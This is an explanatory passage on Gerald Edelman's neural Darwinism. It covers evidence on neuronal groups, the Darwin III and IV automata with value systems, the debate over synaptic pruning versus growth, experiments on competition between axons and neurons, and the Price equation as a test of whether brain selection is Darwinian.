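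Edelman also had evidence, including the patchy local structure of much of the cortex. In the visual cortex, for example, strips of cells that respond mainly to one eye alternate with strips that respond mainly to the other. Two further findings bear more directly on whether neighbouring neurons act as a unit.

In the 1980s Michael Merzenich, Jon Kaas and their colleagues mapped the part of the cortex that responds to touch in adult monkeys. When they cut a nerve or repeatedly stimulated the same patch of skin, the borders between the areas for different parts of the hand moved. The borders were no more than one or two cells wide both before and after the change. This is surprising, because the incoming axons spread over much greater distances, and cells near a border probably receive signals from both sides. Edelman argued that if each neuron came to respond to one part of the hand independently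 of its neighbors, the border should be blurred, or cells responding to different parts should be intermixed. In a 1987 simulation, competing groups of neurons produced borders that stayed sharp as they moved.

The argument shows that neighbours influence one another, but neurons could do that without forming distinct groups. At one point, the 1987 book defined a group as cells with the same receptive field (the area of skin or visual space to which a cell responds), but the physiologist Horace Barlow objected that neighbouring cells in the visual cortex don't have identical receptive fields. Patton and Parisi report that when one of the reviewers asked Edelman about this, he replied that he had meant similar receptive fields. They thought such carelessness over a crucial definition made the theory hard to accept.

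Later imaging fit Edelman's expectation in cats but not in rats. In 2005 Kenichi Ohki, Clay Reid and their colleagues recorded hundreds of neighbouring neurons at once in the visual cortex. In cats, neurons with similar preferences lay together, and the borders between clusters could be as sharp as a single cell. In rats, neurons that preferred different orientations were mixed together in the salt-and-pepper pattern that Edelman had thought groups would prevent, so a visual cortex can evidently work without compact blocks of similar neurons.

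**Synchronized firing.** In 1989 Charles Gray and Wolf Singer showed moving bars to cats and recorded both the firing of individual neurons in the visual cortex and the local field potential, which reflects the combined activity of many nearby cells. The two rose and fell together about 40 times a second, but only while the bar was present. If neighbouring neurons had fired independently, their rhythms would have tended to cancel out in the combined signal, so Edelman called the result direct evidence for neuronal groups.

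Edelman also saw evidence for reentry in synchronized neural activity. Two objects shown together produced separate patterns of synchrony, and distant brain areas could oscillate in step. In a 1991 experiment, neurons in the two halves of the brain also synchronized, but not when researchers had cut the fibres connecting the halves.

The rhythms exist, but later research has cast doubt on the idea that they bind features into objects. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner showed monkeys overlapping patterns that look either like one moving surface or like two sliding past each other. Neurons in a motion area were no more synchronized when the patterns looked like one surface than when they looked like two. In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found that the frequency of the rhythm depends on contrast, so two parts of one object with different contrast would tend to oscillate at different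 rates. These findings weaken the case for reentry as a solution to the binding problem more than the case for groups, since cells can act together locally even if their rhythm doesn't bind features into objects.

Evidence from newer methods supports a somewhat different unit, the "cell assembly". Hebb had proposed that neurons which repeatedly fire together form such an assembly, whose members can be scattered among cells that don't belong to it. In 2019 Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and their colleagues found such sets of neurons in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to lick in response to a pattern. Activating just two well-chosen neurons with light could reactivate the whole set and make a mouse lick when no pattern was present. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that combined its wiring with recordings of the neurons'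 activity. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to be connected, both within and between areas.

Edelman was therefore largely right that sets of strongly connected neurons act together. The evidence is weaker for his claim that these sets are compact local groups, and none of these experiments shows that such groups compete as units.

### Darwin III, an automaton with an eye and an arm

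Edelman's group built a series of simulated nervous systems to test whether the theory's parts could work together. *Synthetic neural modeling* (Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, 1990) explains that the group used Darwin I to examine pattern recognition and degeneracy in general terms, introduced units with some properties of neurons in Darwin II, and added behaviour in Darwin III.

Darwin III was a stationary simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. It had simulated neurons for vision, touch at the tip of the arm, and sensing joint positions. A random number generator controlled how objects of various shapes moved across its field of view, and a separate generator supplied the first activity in its nervous system. The programmers specified the creature's anatomy and the rules for changing synapses, but not its movements.

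Edelman and Reeke's patent, *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*, describes an automaton of very similar design in more detail. Its connections typically have a strength of 0.5 to 1.0 within a group and 0.3 between groups. This difference makes the cells of a group act together, but a cell can still change groups without disrupting the whole system.

At first the eye and arm moved at random, so the system needed a way to tell useful movements from useless ones. Edelman gave it value systems, inherited structures that signal when behaviour has had a good result. One of Darwin III's values was "seeing is better than not seeing". Whenever light strongly stimulated the centre of the retina, this value system strengthened the synapses that had just been active, since they might have caused the movement that brought the light there.

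A simplified rule shows how this trains the eye. It adds a third factor, the value signal v, to Hebb's rule:

Δw = η × x × y × v

Suppose a neuron fires when a light is to the left. It connects to two motor cells, one that turns the eye left and one that turns it right, and each connection has strength 0.50. Let η be 0.1, and let active cells have activity 1.

| Random movement | Where the light ends up | v | New strength of the connection used |
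|---|---|---|---|
| Eye turns left | Centre of the retina | 1 | 0.60 |
| Eye turns right | Further from the centre | 0 | 0.50 |

After five successful turns to the left, that connection has doubled to 1.00, while the other is still at 0.50. A light on the left now tends to turn the eye left. In the patented design, the cells for left and right also inhibit each other, so the stronger response suppresses the weaker one. The actual rule can also weaken a connection when only one of its two cells is active. The value signal varies in strength, from weak for an object at the edge of view to strong for one at the centre.

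The arm learned in a similar way. Its value system responded most strongly when the hand was near the object. Before training, the arm moved in many directions from its starting position, and afterwards most movements went to the target. This learning process addressed a puzzle posed by the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. An arm with several joints can reach the same point in many ways, so the target alone doesn't determine how each joint should move. Darwin III selected whichever combinations of movements had worked, rather than calculating a unique solution.

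Finally, Edelman and his colleagues tested whether Darwin III could sort objects. The arm felt its way around an object's edge while the eye looked at it, and reentry linked the visual signals to those from the arm. The system responded by flailing the arm or keeping it still. They gave the system eight trials with each of 55 objects. It divided the objects into two classes, tending to flail at those that were both striped and bumpy but not at those that were smooth or had no stripes.

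The recognition was modest, but no line of the program defined the two classes. The designers influenced the outcome in other ways, since according to Edelman and Reeke, whoever sets up the automaton may choose its feature detectors to suit the objects it will have to sort. Darwin III's world was therefore less unlabelled than the theory supposes an animal's world to be. Edelman acknowledged that choices about the network and the stimuli might have unintentionally biased its behaviour.

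When the researchers removed the value networks, the automata showed "no convergent behavior". They still had varied neuronal groups and synapses that changed with activity, but their movements no longer settled into useful patterns. In this model at least, variation and competition are not enough without something to indicate which results are good.

### Darwin IV and its robot

Edelman's group connected its next simulated nervous system, Darwin IV, to a real robot so that it would not have to invent the environment as well as the brain. The robot, NOMAD, was a metre high and moved on wheels. It had a camera for vision and a "snout" with an electromagnet that could pick up blocks. A supercomputer ran the nervous system and exchanged radio signals with the robot.

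Darwin IV learned to follow a randomly moving light, to approach coloured blocks and carry them to a home position, and to sort the blocks. Its snout could sense whether a block conducted electricity, and the contact set off a value signal. After several contacts, the robot could tell the blocks apart by how much light they reflected, wherever they lay. The behaviour did not occur when the researchers cut or interfered with the value circuits. Edelman (2007) describes later devices that could also reverse what they had learned after the experimenters switched the cues for good and bad outcomes.

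### Is a value system instruction by reward?

Edelman denied that the built-in signal acts as a teacher, even though the system learns only when that signal marks a result as good. The signal comes from the creature's own inherited structures and not from "any measure of error supplied by an external observer or device". It also leaves most of the solution unspecified. The preference for light at the centre of the retina contains no information about which muscles to use, or about stripes or bumps. Two versions of Darwin III never behaved identically, though both tended towards behaviour that their values favoured.

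Edelman was right to call this selection, given the distinction between the tailor and the shop. The creature first makes a movement as part of its own varied activity, and the value signal then only makes that movement more or less likely to recur, whereas an instructing signal would specify the correct movement. Learning by reward is therefore a kind of selection, as it was in Changeux's card-sorting model.

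Edelman's contrast with error is less convincing. The patented automaton computes one value signal by scaling and smoothing the change in distance between the hand and the object since the previous moment. An engineer could use the same distance as a measure of error. The designers also chose what the automaton would value, much as an animal trainer chooses what to reward. Edelman could reply that evolution makes this choice in a real animal, but the guidance still comes from outside the competition between groups.

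*Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* places the models of both Edelman and Changeux among "hill-climbing" methods, which try small variations and keep the improvements. Its summary of the two theories describes neuronal groups as competing for stimulation and reward.

Competing for reward and competing for stimulation have different consequences for the whole animal. A group that competes for reward has to contribute to behaviour that the value system favours, so its success is tied to the animal's, but only as closely as the value system tracks what the animal needs. For example, a value system that favours seeing over not seeing would also strengthen a circuit that keeps the eye on a bright but useless object. A group that competes for stimulation can expand just because its inputs are often active. Barlow asked what an animal would gain from having more and more cells do much the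 same job, and Patton and Parisi found no clear answer in the book. Such growth could meet the second test for a self-serving subsystem, but the lack of a clear benefit is not evidence of the harm that the third test requires.

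## Does pruning or growth shape brain circuits?

Changeux and Edelman both assumed that a young brain produces more variety than it keeps. In the 1990s several neurobiologists objected that developing circuits gain far more connections than they lose. Dale Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle argued this in a 1996 article, *Is Neural Development Darwinian?* *The neural basis of cognitive development* (Quartz and Sejnowski, 1997) developed the objection into a rival theory, "neural constructivism", in which activity directs where axons and dendrites grow, and this growth builds the circuits that represent the world.

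### The case for growth

Purves and his coauthors assembled evidence that neuronal branches and synapses multiply as an animal matures. Garson (2012) explains in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* that they reasoned the total number of synapses should fall if one burst of formation is followed by a long period of elimination. In the human brain, however, the total rises from birth to puberty. As Raevsky, Alexandrov and colleagues summarize it, Purves's group concluded that enthusiasm for the idea of "winnowing an initial excess" obscures how much of the mammalian brain's development is construction.

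Quartz and Sejnowski illustrate the scale of this growth with measurements from 1961. The basal dendrites of a typical cell in the human frontal cortex total about 200 micrometres in length at birth, 2,000 at six months, 3,000 at two years and nearly 7,000 in adults. Synapses become sparser along the dendrites, but the dendrites lengthen so much that, on this account, the cell still ends up with more synapses.

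That is clearly true if the count starts at birth, but less clear if it starts in early childhood. The counts by Petanjek and colleagues imply that a cell loses between half and two-thirds of its spines after childhood, if its dendrites have reached roughly adult length by age three. If the dendrites instead grow from 3,000 to 7,000 micrometres after age two, the extra length roughly cancels the fall in spine density. The size of the net loss therefore depends on which measurements of dendrite length are right.

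Quartz and Sejnowski also argued that pruning could hardly explain the skills a monkey acquires before pruning begins. In a 1994 study of macaques, synaptic density in the prefrontal cortex peaked at about two months and did not start to fall until puberty. The brain was still growing during those years, so a steady density meant that it was adding synapses.

Learning can add synapses in adults too. In a 1990 experiment, rats that learned difficult movements gained 25 percent more synapses per neuron in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Rats that exercised without learning much gained none. But Arnold Scheibel, in a commentary on Quartz and Sejnowski's article, cited rats from stimulating cages that had fewer but larger synaptic contacts in the cortex and learned mazes faster than other rats.

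Quartz and Sejnowski relied partly on a 1992 experiment to argue that activity guides growth to particular places, which an increase in synapses after learning would not show. Researchers removed the eyes of newborn hamsters, and neurons in a visual area of the midbrain redirected their dendrites towards axons that carry signals about touch. Most of these neurons came to respond to touch. The available input evidently influenced both where the dendrites grew and what the neurons responded to. But removing an eye destroys its axons as well as their activity, so the experiment can't separate the effects of losing each.

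Their proposed mechanism extends Hebb's rule from strengthening synapses to growing branches. The chance that a dendrite branches at a given tip is proportional to the strength of the synapses nearby. Neighbouring axons often carry related signals, so new branches would tend to meet related inputs. A gas such as nitric oxide, which spreads from active synapses through the surrounding tissue, could carry the signal to grow.

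Quartz and Sejnowski thought that such growth would also make a brain better at learning. A small network with fixed connections may be unable to represent what it has to learn, while a large one can represent so many possibilities that it needs a vast number of examples to rule out the wrong ones. A network that starts small and adds structure in response to the problem might avoid both difficulties, without needing genes that encode detailed knowledge of the problem.

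### The selectionists' replies

Selectionists objected that their critics had oversimplified their position. Changeux replied to Purves and his coauthors that growth and elimination alternate repeatedly, so selection is compatible with a rising total number of connections. Sporns (1997) replied similarly in *Variation and selection in neural function*, arguing that selectionism requires variation, interaction with the environment, and the strengthening or weakening of some variants relative to others. None of these requires the brain to finish growing before selection starts.

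In a commentary on Quartz and Sejnowski's article, George Reeke, who had worked with Edelman on the Darwin automata, wrote that selection need not remove anything, since a losing synapse may only become weaker. He also pointed out that size is a poor measure of complexity, because a network can become more complex by rearranging a fixed number of connections.

Reeke objected mainly to the idea of directed growth. A synapse can only prove useful once it transmits signals, so if growth produced the right synapse beforehand, an effect would have to precede its cause. Reeke compared this to a mutation that arises because an animal needs it. A gas spreading through the tissue could not solve the problem, because it would reach neighbouring synapses in nearly equal amounts and so could not control each one separately.

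Quartz and Sejnowski answered that there are many possibilities between random growth and a separate instruction for every synapse. They also denied inventing the view they attacked. In 1989 Changeux and Dehaene had written that "activity does not create novel connections" but helps to eliminate existing ones. This claim would be wrong if activity influenced growth, even if growth occurred in repeated rounds.

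### Growing connections and choosing among them

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 possible partners within reach, and ten of them would be useful. A system that chooses from a fixed stock of connections forms all 1,000 and later drops 990. It has to build and maintain the surplus, and the neuron can never gain a partner outside the original 1,000. The birdsong network of Dehaene, Changeux and Nadal had this limitation.

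A system that grows connections as needed might start with a few and sprout others beside the most active ones. If it connects to 50 partners and eight are useful, it has to remove only 42 connections. It may also reach partners that were too far away at the start. However, it needs a signal that shows where to grow, and it may miss useful partners that are far from any active synapse.

Reeke is right about the 42. Growth can make a useful connection more likely, but the neuron still has to test each one after it forms. Quartz and Sejnowski accept this, since they describe growth as partly random and expect some of its results to be eliminated. Reeke and they therefore disagree about how much of the narrowing of possible connections happens before synapses form.

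The balance between pruning and growth seems to differ between pathways. In another commentary on the article, Henry Kennedy and Colette Dehay wrote that in monkeys, the connections that carry signals forward from one visual area to the next grew to roughly the right places early on, with little pruning, while those that carry signals back underwent a massive reorganization by selection. They also cautioned that much of the cortex's wiring forms before signals from the outside world reach it. Growth at that stage can't be learning about the environment, though it may depend on spontaneous activity.

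Rossi's *Evolutionary Mechanisms and Neural Adaptation* attributes the number of neurons mostly to selection and their connections mostly to growth. This is a useful first approximation, but growth can be competitive too. Neuroscience News' *Growing Neurons Gain an Edge by Making Connections* reports that the dendrites of growing neurons compete to form connections, and that a dendrite that succeeds is more likely to keep growing.

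Counting gains and losses therefore can't show whether parts compete. Garson's better criterion is whether what happens to one part affects another's survival. Suppose neuron A connects to C, and B connects to D. The first synapse grows stronger because A and C often fire together, and the second weakens because B and D don't. The first has done better, but this isn't selection if neither synapse affects the other's chances. An experimenter can test for this by changing one part and watching what happens to the other.

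### Removing a rival at the neuromuscular junction

The neuromuscular junction is a good place for this test because the outcome is clear. Each muscle fibre keeps just one of its axons. In a mouse neck muscle, about half the junctions still have more than one axon at one week of age, nearly always two. By two weeks, fewer than one in a thousand do. *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions* (Robinson, 2012) lists three possible explanations: the extra axons withdraw at random, the neuron and muscle determine in advance which axon will stay, or the axons compete.

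In 2003 Mario Buffelli, Joshua Sanes, Jeff Lichtman and colleagues tested whether an axon's strength affects the outcome. They used genetically altered mice in which some motor axons could not make acetylcholine, the chemical that carries the signal to the muscle. When an impaired axon shared a junction with a normal one, competition strongly favoured the normal axon. Later work with cultured cells showed that activity also affects the outcome. In *Tumor necrosis factor alpha mediates neuromuscular synapse elimination*, researchers grew two motor neurons on one muscle cell and made one neuron sensitive to light. When they activated it with pulses of blue light, the other neuron's axon gradually retracted.

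These experiments show that the stronger or more active axon has an advantage. In *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, Turney and Lichtman (2012) tested whether the losing axon withdraws because of its rival by removing the rival. They used seven- or eight-day-old mice with fluorescent motor axons. At junctions with two axons, they destroyed one with a laser without damaging the other, closed the wound and looked again the next day. The experiment failed at 87 other muscle fibres, for instance because connective tissue hid the junction or the mouse died after surgery.

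At 14 junctions, the researchers removed the axon that looked likely to take over. The remaining axons initially covered 12 percent of the junction on average, and two covered only 1 percent, but none withdrew. Of the 13 junctions examined after 24 hours, 12 were completely covered by the remaining axon. At the other, its coverage had expanded from 30 to 75 percent.

Turney and Lichtman put the probability that all 14 weaker axons would have stayed by chance at less than 0.0000003. This figure overstates the evidence because it is based on how often such axons eventually lose. Elimination normally continues for several more days, so some losing axons would have been there the next morning anyway. The expansion is more convincing, because an axon that was due to leave instead spread over the whole junction within a day.

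The researchers also tried this at 18 junctions where the losing axon had already pulled back. When they destroyed the winner, ten of the 18 losing axons grew back at least part of the way over the junction. Losing had therefore not set off an irreversible programme of withdrawal, at least in those ten. An axon's earlier weakness also didn't mean it couldn't supply the muscle, since even those that started with 1 percent took over completely.

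The result supports Changeux's idea that one synapse can replace another without being better for the animal. The winner also spreads over the places its rival leaves, which shows that elimination and growth work together. But competition may not explain every lost nerve ending. *Muscarinic Receptors in Developmental Axonal Competition at the Neuromuscular Junction* mentions a separate, non-competitive reduction in the number of endings that one motor neuron can support.

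As in Changeux's model, competition between axons seems harmless to the muscle, and because it favours stronger axons, it helps make the remaining connection effective.

### Closing one eye or both

In a normal cat, about 80 percent of cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. When Hubel and Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for the first few months of life, the vast majority of cells came to respond only to the eye that had stayed open.

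Depriving an eye of input damages its connections much more when the other eye is active than when both are deprived, as one would expect if the two sets of connections compete. If connections simply withered without input, depriving both eyes should damage both sets in the same way. But kittens raised in the dark keep about as many cells that respond to both eyes as normal kittens do.

But in two studies of cats with both eyes closed, neurons in the visual cortex had 30 and 32 percent fewer synapses than normal. The overall number of synapses thus depends on how much input the cortex receives, an effect constructivists can point to. Selectionists can point to the division between the eyes, which depends on how their inputs compare.

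Researchers have also disagreed about how the closed eye loses territory. A 1991 study that Quartz and Sejnowski emphasize found that one type of axon from the closed eye's pathway had failed to grow rather than shrinking, while the open eye's axons had grown faster and further than usual. In 1993 Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker found that within a week of one eye's closure, its axons had retracted and lost branches, while the open eye's axons had more branches than those of a normal kitten. The closed eye's axons can evidently shrink or fail to grow, and competition can cause either.

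Ordinary development of the visual cortex also combines pruning and growth. Antonini and Stryker found that during the first week in which the two eyes' inputs separate, the typical axon grew from about 35 branch points to 96, and from 7.5 to 12.8 millimetres in total length, while some branches disappeared.

Axons may be competing for a trophic factor, a substance from the target cell that keeps neurons or their connections alive. Garson reports that connections from the two eyes did not separate as usual when researchers infused extra trophic factor into the cortex, and that connections from both eyes decayed when researchers withheld it. This fits competition for a scarce supply, much like that for the substance μ in Changeux's 1983 model. But an excess of a growth-promoting substance might also blur the pattern by making axons grow everywhere, so the experiments don't prove that axons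 compete for the normal supply.

A kitten with one eye closed benefits from giving more of its cortex to the working eye. But if the closed eye is reopened after the first few months, the cat sees poorly through it. Connections that win a competition for cortex can therefore keep it after the conditions that made this useful have changed.

### Microglia and the removal of synapses

For over a decade, microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, have been the main candidates for removing unwanted synapses. In 2012 Dorothy Schafer, Beth Stevens and their colleagues studied young mice and found pieces of axons from the eyes inside microglia in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. When they silenced one eye, the microglia engulfed more of that eye's inputs. This suggested that microglia helped determine which eye's inputs survived by removing the less active ones.

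More recent work shows that brain circuits can develop without microglia. O'Keeffe, Booker and colleagues (2025) studied mice that lacked these cells because of a genetic change. The number and maturation of synapses were largely normal in the hippocampus and cortex, and inputs from the two eyes still separated in the thalamus.

The two findings are compatible. The 2025 result shows that the eyes' inputs can separate without microglia, but microglia may still contribute in a normal brain, since other cells such as astrocytes might take over their work in a mouse that never had them. Even in a normal mouse, finding a synapse inside a microglial cell doesn't show whether the cell selected that synapse for removal or cleared it away after it had already lost out to other synapses.

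### Why neurons die

The classic explanation for the death of young neurons is that they compete for a limited supply of trophic factors from their targets. More motor neurons survive if an experimenter grafts an extra limb onto an embryo, and fewer survive if the experimenter removes one. Tracing studies showed that many neurons die even after reaching a target, contrary to the early interpretation that they die because they never reach one. Competition for a limited supply explains why neurons that reach a target can still die.

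The supply could be limited because targets make too little of the factor or because they have too few sites where an axon can collect it. A third hypothesis is that well-supplied neurons release a signal that kills poorly supplied ones. Under all three hypotheses, one neuron's success reduces another's chance of survival.

This kind of death can remove wiring mistakes. In chick embryos, a few neurons that should connect to the eye on the opposite side of the head send their axons to the eye on their own side, and 80 to 90 percent of these misdirected neurons die. But survival doesn't always depend on an active connection. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Summary*, a textbook digest, motor neurons die only if their target muscles are electrically active.

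In 2012, Derek Southwell and colleagues tested the competitive explanation for cortical interneurons by transplanting young interneurons into the cortex of mice, in numbers that varied 200-fold. About the same fraction of the transplanted cells died whatever the size of the graft, whereas competition for a limited supply of trophic factor should have killed a larger fraction of the larger grafts. The cells also died at the age they would have died in their original brain, rather than when the host's own interneurons did. Removing the main receptor for trophic factors in the brain made no difference to the transplanted cells.

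These results are strong evidence against the idea that interneurons compete for a fixed supply of a survival signal from the host's cortex. But as Southwell and colleagues acknowledged, interneurons might still compete for a signal that they provide to one another. The supply would then grow with the number of cells, so the fraction that died could stay constant.

In 2018 Myrto Denaxa and colleagues found that making interneurons more active saved some of them from dying, and Wong and colleagues reported that the activity of surrounding pyramidal cells also affects how many survive. The age at which interneurons are vulnerable appears to be built in, but activity influences which of them die.

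Interneurons' survival could depend on activity without the cells competing. Each interneuron might die whenever its own activity falls below some threshold, just as a plant in a separate pot dies if nobody waters it. If interneurons compete, making half of them more active should kill more of the others. If each has its own threshold, the others should be unaffected, or might even benefit from changes in the network's activity. The increased survival of the stimulated cells fits both explanations.

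### Which losses are competitive

The best evidence for competition comes from axons at the neuromuscular junction and from connections between the eyes and the visual cortex. In both cases, changing one competitor changes what happens to the other. The death of motor neurons is probably competitive as well, but the evidence from limbs is less direct, because grafting or removing a limb changes the supply of what the neurons compete for, not the number of neurons competing. Whether the death of cortical interneurons is competitive is still an open question.

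The evidence that synapses are lost through competition is weakest for the long decline of synapses in the human prefrontal cortex, the loss most often described as pruning. Spine counts from people who died at different ages can show that older brains have fewer spines, but not whether one spine disappeared because its neighbour survived.

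## Is selection in the brain Darwinian?

An axon that wins the competition at a neuromuscular junction spreads over the muscle fibre but has no offspring. In Darwin's theory, the winners reproduce and their descendants inherit what made them successful. Whether the brain's competitions are Darwinian depends on how much of that theory the word "selection" implies. Three prominent biologists disagreed about this after Edelman's book appeared in 1987.

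### Crick, Michod and Edelman

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, reviewed the book in 1989 under the title "Neuronal Edelmanism". According to the talk abstract *The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis*, he used this name because he could find nothing in the theory that multiplies and has hereditary variation. Fernando and colleagues quote him as writing that he had found no "worthwhile analogy" between natural selection and the developing brain, and that Edelman had not presented one. He accepted that one could speak of selection among synapses, since strengthening a connection resembles the multiplication of successful immune cells. But he thought a "theory of synaptic selection" would describe almost every theory of neural networks.

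Crick also criticized the book in public. According to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he told an audience in San Diego that the book contained good ideas, but that readers should not conclude from the good parts that the whole was good.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod had reviewed the same book and found the analogy close. Organisms better suited to their environment leave more offspring, and because offspring inherit genes, the mix of genotypes in the population changes. In the brain, some neuronal groups respond more strongly to a stimulus because of their connections, and synapses then change according to fixed rules, which alters the probabilities of later responses. A group's chance of responding again thus corresponds to an organism's reproductive success. Groups don't reproduce, but in Michod's view the rules of synaptic change take the place of replication, because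 a group's later state resembles its earlier one much as a child resembles a parent.

Crick replied in 1990 that it was "very loose talk" to call organisms or populations units of selection, because only genes really are. Fernando and colleagues don't share this worry, since evolutionary biologists have careful models of selection at several levels at once.

Edelman sided with Michod in 1993. He wrote that critics such as Crick and Barlow had misunderstood selection, and that "neural Darwinism" was "not inappropriate" as a metaphor. He argued that the brain continually generates variety and that selection acts on it at many levels, from migrating cells to the strengths of synapses. This is a fairly modest defence, because a metaphor can be apt even if nothing in the brain evolves. In a 2005 interview, Web of Stories' *Response to criticism of Neural Darwinism*, Edelman said that the theory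 still lacked "the sense of an ending" and did not give him the satisfaction that the antibody problem had.

### Two meanings of selection

Fernando and colleagues argue that the three men were using two different meanings of "selection". George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, had already drawn the distinction. In everyday use, to select is to pick some members out of a set, as a shopper picks apples from a box. Darwin's selection also involves offspring, which are new individuals and not a subset of their parents. Price wanted a general theory that would cover both, and in 1970 he published the equation at its centre:

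w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait of each member of a population, such as how strongly a neuronal group responds to a stimulus. The fitness w is the factor by which that member's weight in the population is multiplied from one round to the next, and w̄ is its average. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait. The covariance, cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive when members with a high z tend to have a high w. The last term, E(wΔz), averages the change in each member's own trait, weighted by that member's fitness.

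Reproduction doesn't appear in the Price equation. Price told a friend that it applies equally to evolution and to someone choosing radio stations by turning a dial.

Suppose three neuronal groups respond to a stimulus with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Learning then multiplies their chances of responding next time by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, respectively.

| Group | Response z | Amplification w | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
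| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 2 | 1.0 | 2.33 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 2.33 − 1 × 2 = 0.33. No group has changed its own response, so the last term of the equation is zero. The average response therefore rises by 0.33, from 2 to 2.33. Selection accounts for the whole increase, although no group has reproduced.

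Suppose each group's response also rises by 1 because the synapses inside it have changed. The last term becomes (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 1) / 3 = 1. The average response rises by 1.33, from 2 to 3.33, and selection accounts for only a quarter of the increase.

Edelman's simulation of the touch area of the cortex began with a confused mass of connections and ended with fairly distinct groups. Crick thought this change was "too extreme" to describe usefully as the selection of groups, and suggested calling it "group formation". But he agreed that the simulation demonstrated selection among synapses.

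Fernando and colleagues concede this problem, but reply that once the groups have settled, selection in Price's sense can act on them. The balance between the two terms in Price's equation also depends on the level of analysis. If a group responds more strongly because learning has strengthened its effective synapses and weakened the rest, the change counts as selection among synapses, but as a change within one member at the level of groups.

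The formation of neuronal groups has been compared to the major transitions in evolution, such as when separate microbes combined into a single complex cell. Selection acted at first on the microbes and later on the combined cells. But those cells reproduce and neuronal groups don't, so the comparison works only under Price's broad definition of selection, which doesn't require reproduction. As of 2012, nobody had applied the Price equation to a simulated network to measure how much of the change was due to selection at each level.

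The equation applies broadly, but it can't predict more than one round ahead. Suppose the amplifications of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 apply again to the three groups, with no change inside them. The average rose by a third in the first round, but it rises by only 0.24 in the second, because group A now makes up a smaller share of the population and the population is less varied. Calculating the second rise requires the full distribution of groups after the first round, and the equation gives only the change in the average. Maynard Smith remarked that he did not understand the Price equation, because he preferred models that specify a mechanism.

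### Do synapses, groups or activity patterns evolve?

For Maynard Smith, a unit of evolution, or replicator, has to meet three conditions: it multiplies, its copies inherit its properties, and the inheritance is not quite exact, so new variants keep appearing. Mules are alive but fail the first condition because they are sterile. Fire multiplies but fails the second because a new fire doesn't inherit properties from the one that lit it. If inherited differences affect how well the units survive or multiply, natural selection follows.

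**Synapses** usually fail the first condition. Hebbian learning strengthens a synapse without producing another one. The repeated formation and loss of synapses in the adult brain comes closer to meeting the condition, because new synapses do appear. They would count as offspring only if they resembled particular older synapses, for example by connecting the same cells.

Neuronal groups vary, and each tends to stay similar to itself from one moment to the next. But amplifying a group doesn't create a second group with the same connections. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory describes selection in Price's sense but "cannot be properly named neural Darwinism".

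**Activity patterns** are the most promising candidates for Darwinian selection in principle. The same neurons can produce many patterns, and a pattern could spread to other neurons without any cell dividing. Changeux's pre-representations do not meet the first condition, because nothing in his theory copies them.

Crick was therefore right that Edelman's groups don't evolve by natural selection as biologists usually understand it, and Michod was right that they undergo selection in a broader sense. The difference also matters for whether a brain could contain self-serving subsystems. A part can persist because of its effects without multiplying, so the lack of replication doesn't rule them out. But unlike a successful tumour cell, a neuronal group leaves no descendants. If it developed a trait that helped it survive at the brain's expense, it could keep the trait but not spread it to other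 groups.

### What replication adds to search

Fernando and colleagues explain the value of replication by imagining robots that search a mountain range for the highest peak, where height represents the quality of a solution. A single robot can take random steps and keep only those that lead upwards, but it may get stuck on a minor peak. Several robots that ignore one another can each get stuck on a different one. If the robots on higher ground get more steps, the search concentrates on promising areas. Fernando and colleagues classify the theories of Changeux and Edelman as this kind of competition without copying. With replication, a robot on high ground can also summon others to its position, so robots stuck on minor peaks become useful again.

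Replication also protects what a search has already found, because a copy can change while the original stays intact. If a circuit has no copy and a change makes it worse, the good version may be lost.

Fernando and colleagues tested these ideas on networks that controlled a robot with a camera. The robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under lighting that varied widely. A perfect score was 1, and randomly generated networks averaged 0.02. Each method had 8 million evaluations to find good networks.

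| Search method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hill-climbing from many random starting points | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Hill-climbers that compete for search time | 0.38 |
| Simple evolutionary algorithm | 0.82 |
| Evolutionary algorithm with copying between neighbours | 1.00 |

The competing hill-climbers followed the same procedure as the algorithm that averaged 1.00, except that they could not copy a good solution over a neighbour's. Removing this replication lowered the average score to 0.38.

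The task favoured replication, however, because good solutions were rare and far apart and the scores were noisy. Hill-climbing can do as well or better where many smooth peaks are easy to reach. In a well-known 1994 comparison, it beat a genetic algorithm, a search method based on natural selection. Fernando and colleagues also note that nobody has fully explained why replication helps when it does, and that real neural networks don't develop the way their robot controllers did.

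Molecules provide a second example. A protein 100 units long can have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences, far too many to make and test. For some simple functions of RNA, a chemist would need at least a billion random molecules for a 50% chance of finding one that works. In simulations with mutation and selection, populations of 10,000 RNA molecules typically reached their target in about 100 generations, or a million molecules in all. The comparison is rough because the targets were different, but the simulations needed far fewer molecules.

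In 1997 T. Van Belle applied the argument to Edelman's work by re-running Darwin I, the early simulation of pattern recognition, with replication added. The system adapted much better. Van Belle also showed that if groups change and can't return to their previous form, they can lose good solutions, so they aren't even hill-climbers. Van Belle concluded that Edelman's process amounts to random search and that calling it Darwinism is misleading.

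Fernando and colleagues agree about the name but think "random search" is an overstatement. Several kinds of network improve without making copies or keeping any record of their earlier states, including networks whose synapses vary at random and respond to reward. Edelman's later models support this reply, since Darwin III learned useful movements under the guidance of its value systems without replicating anything.

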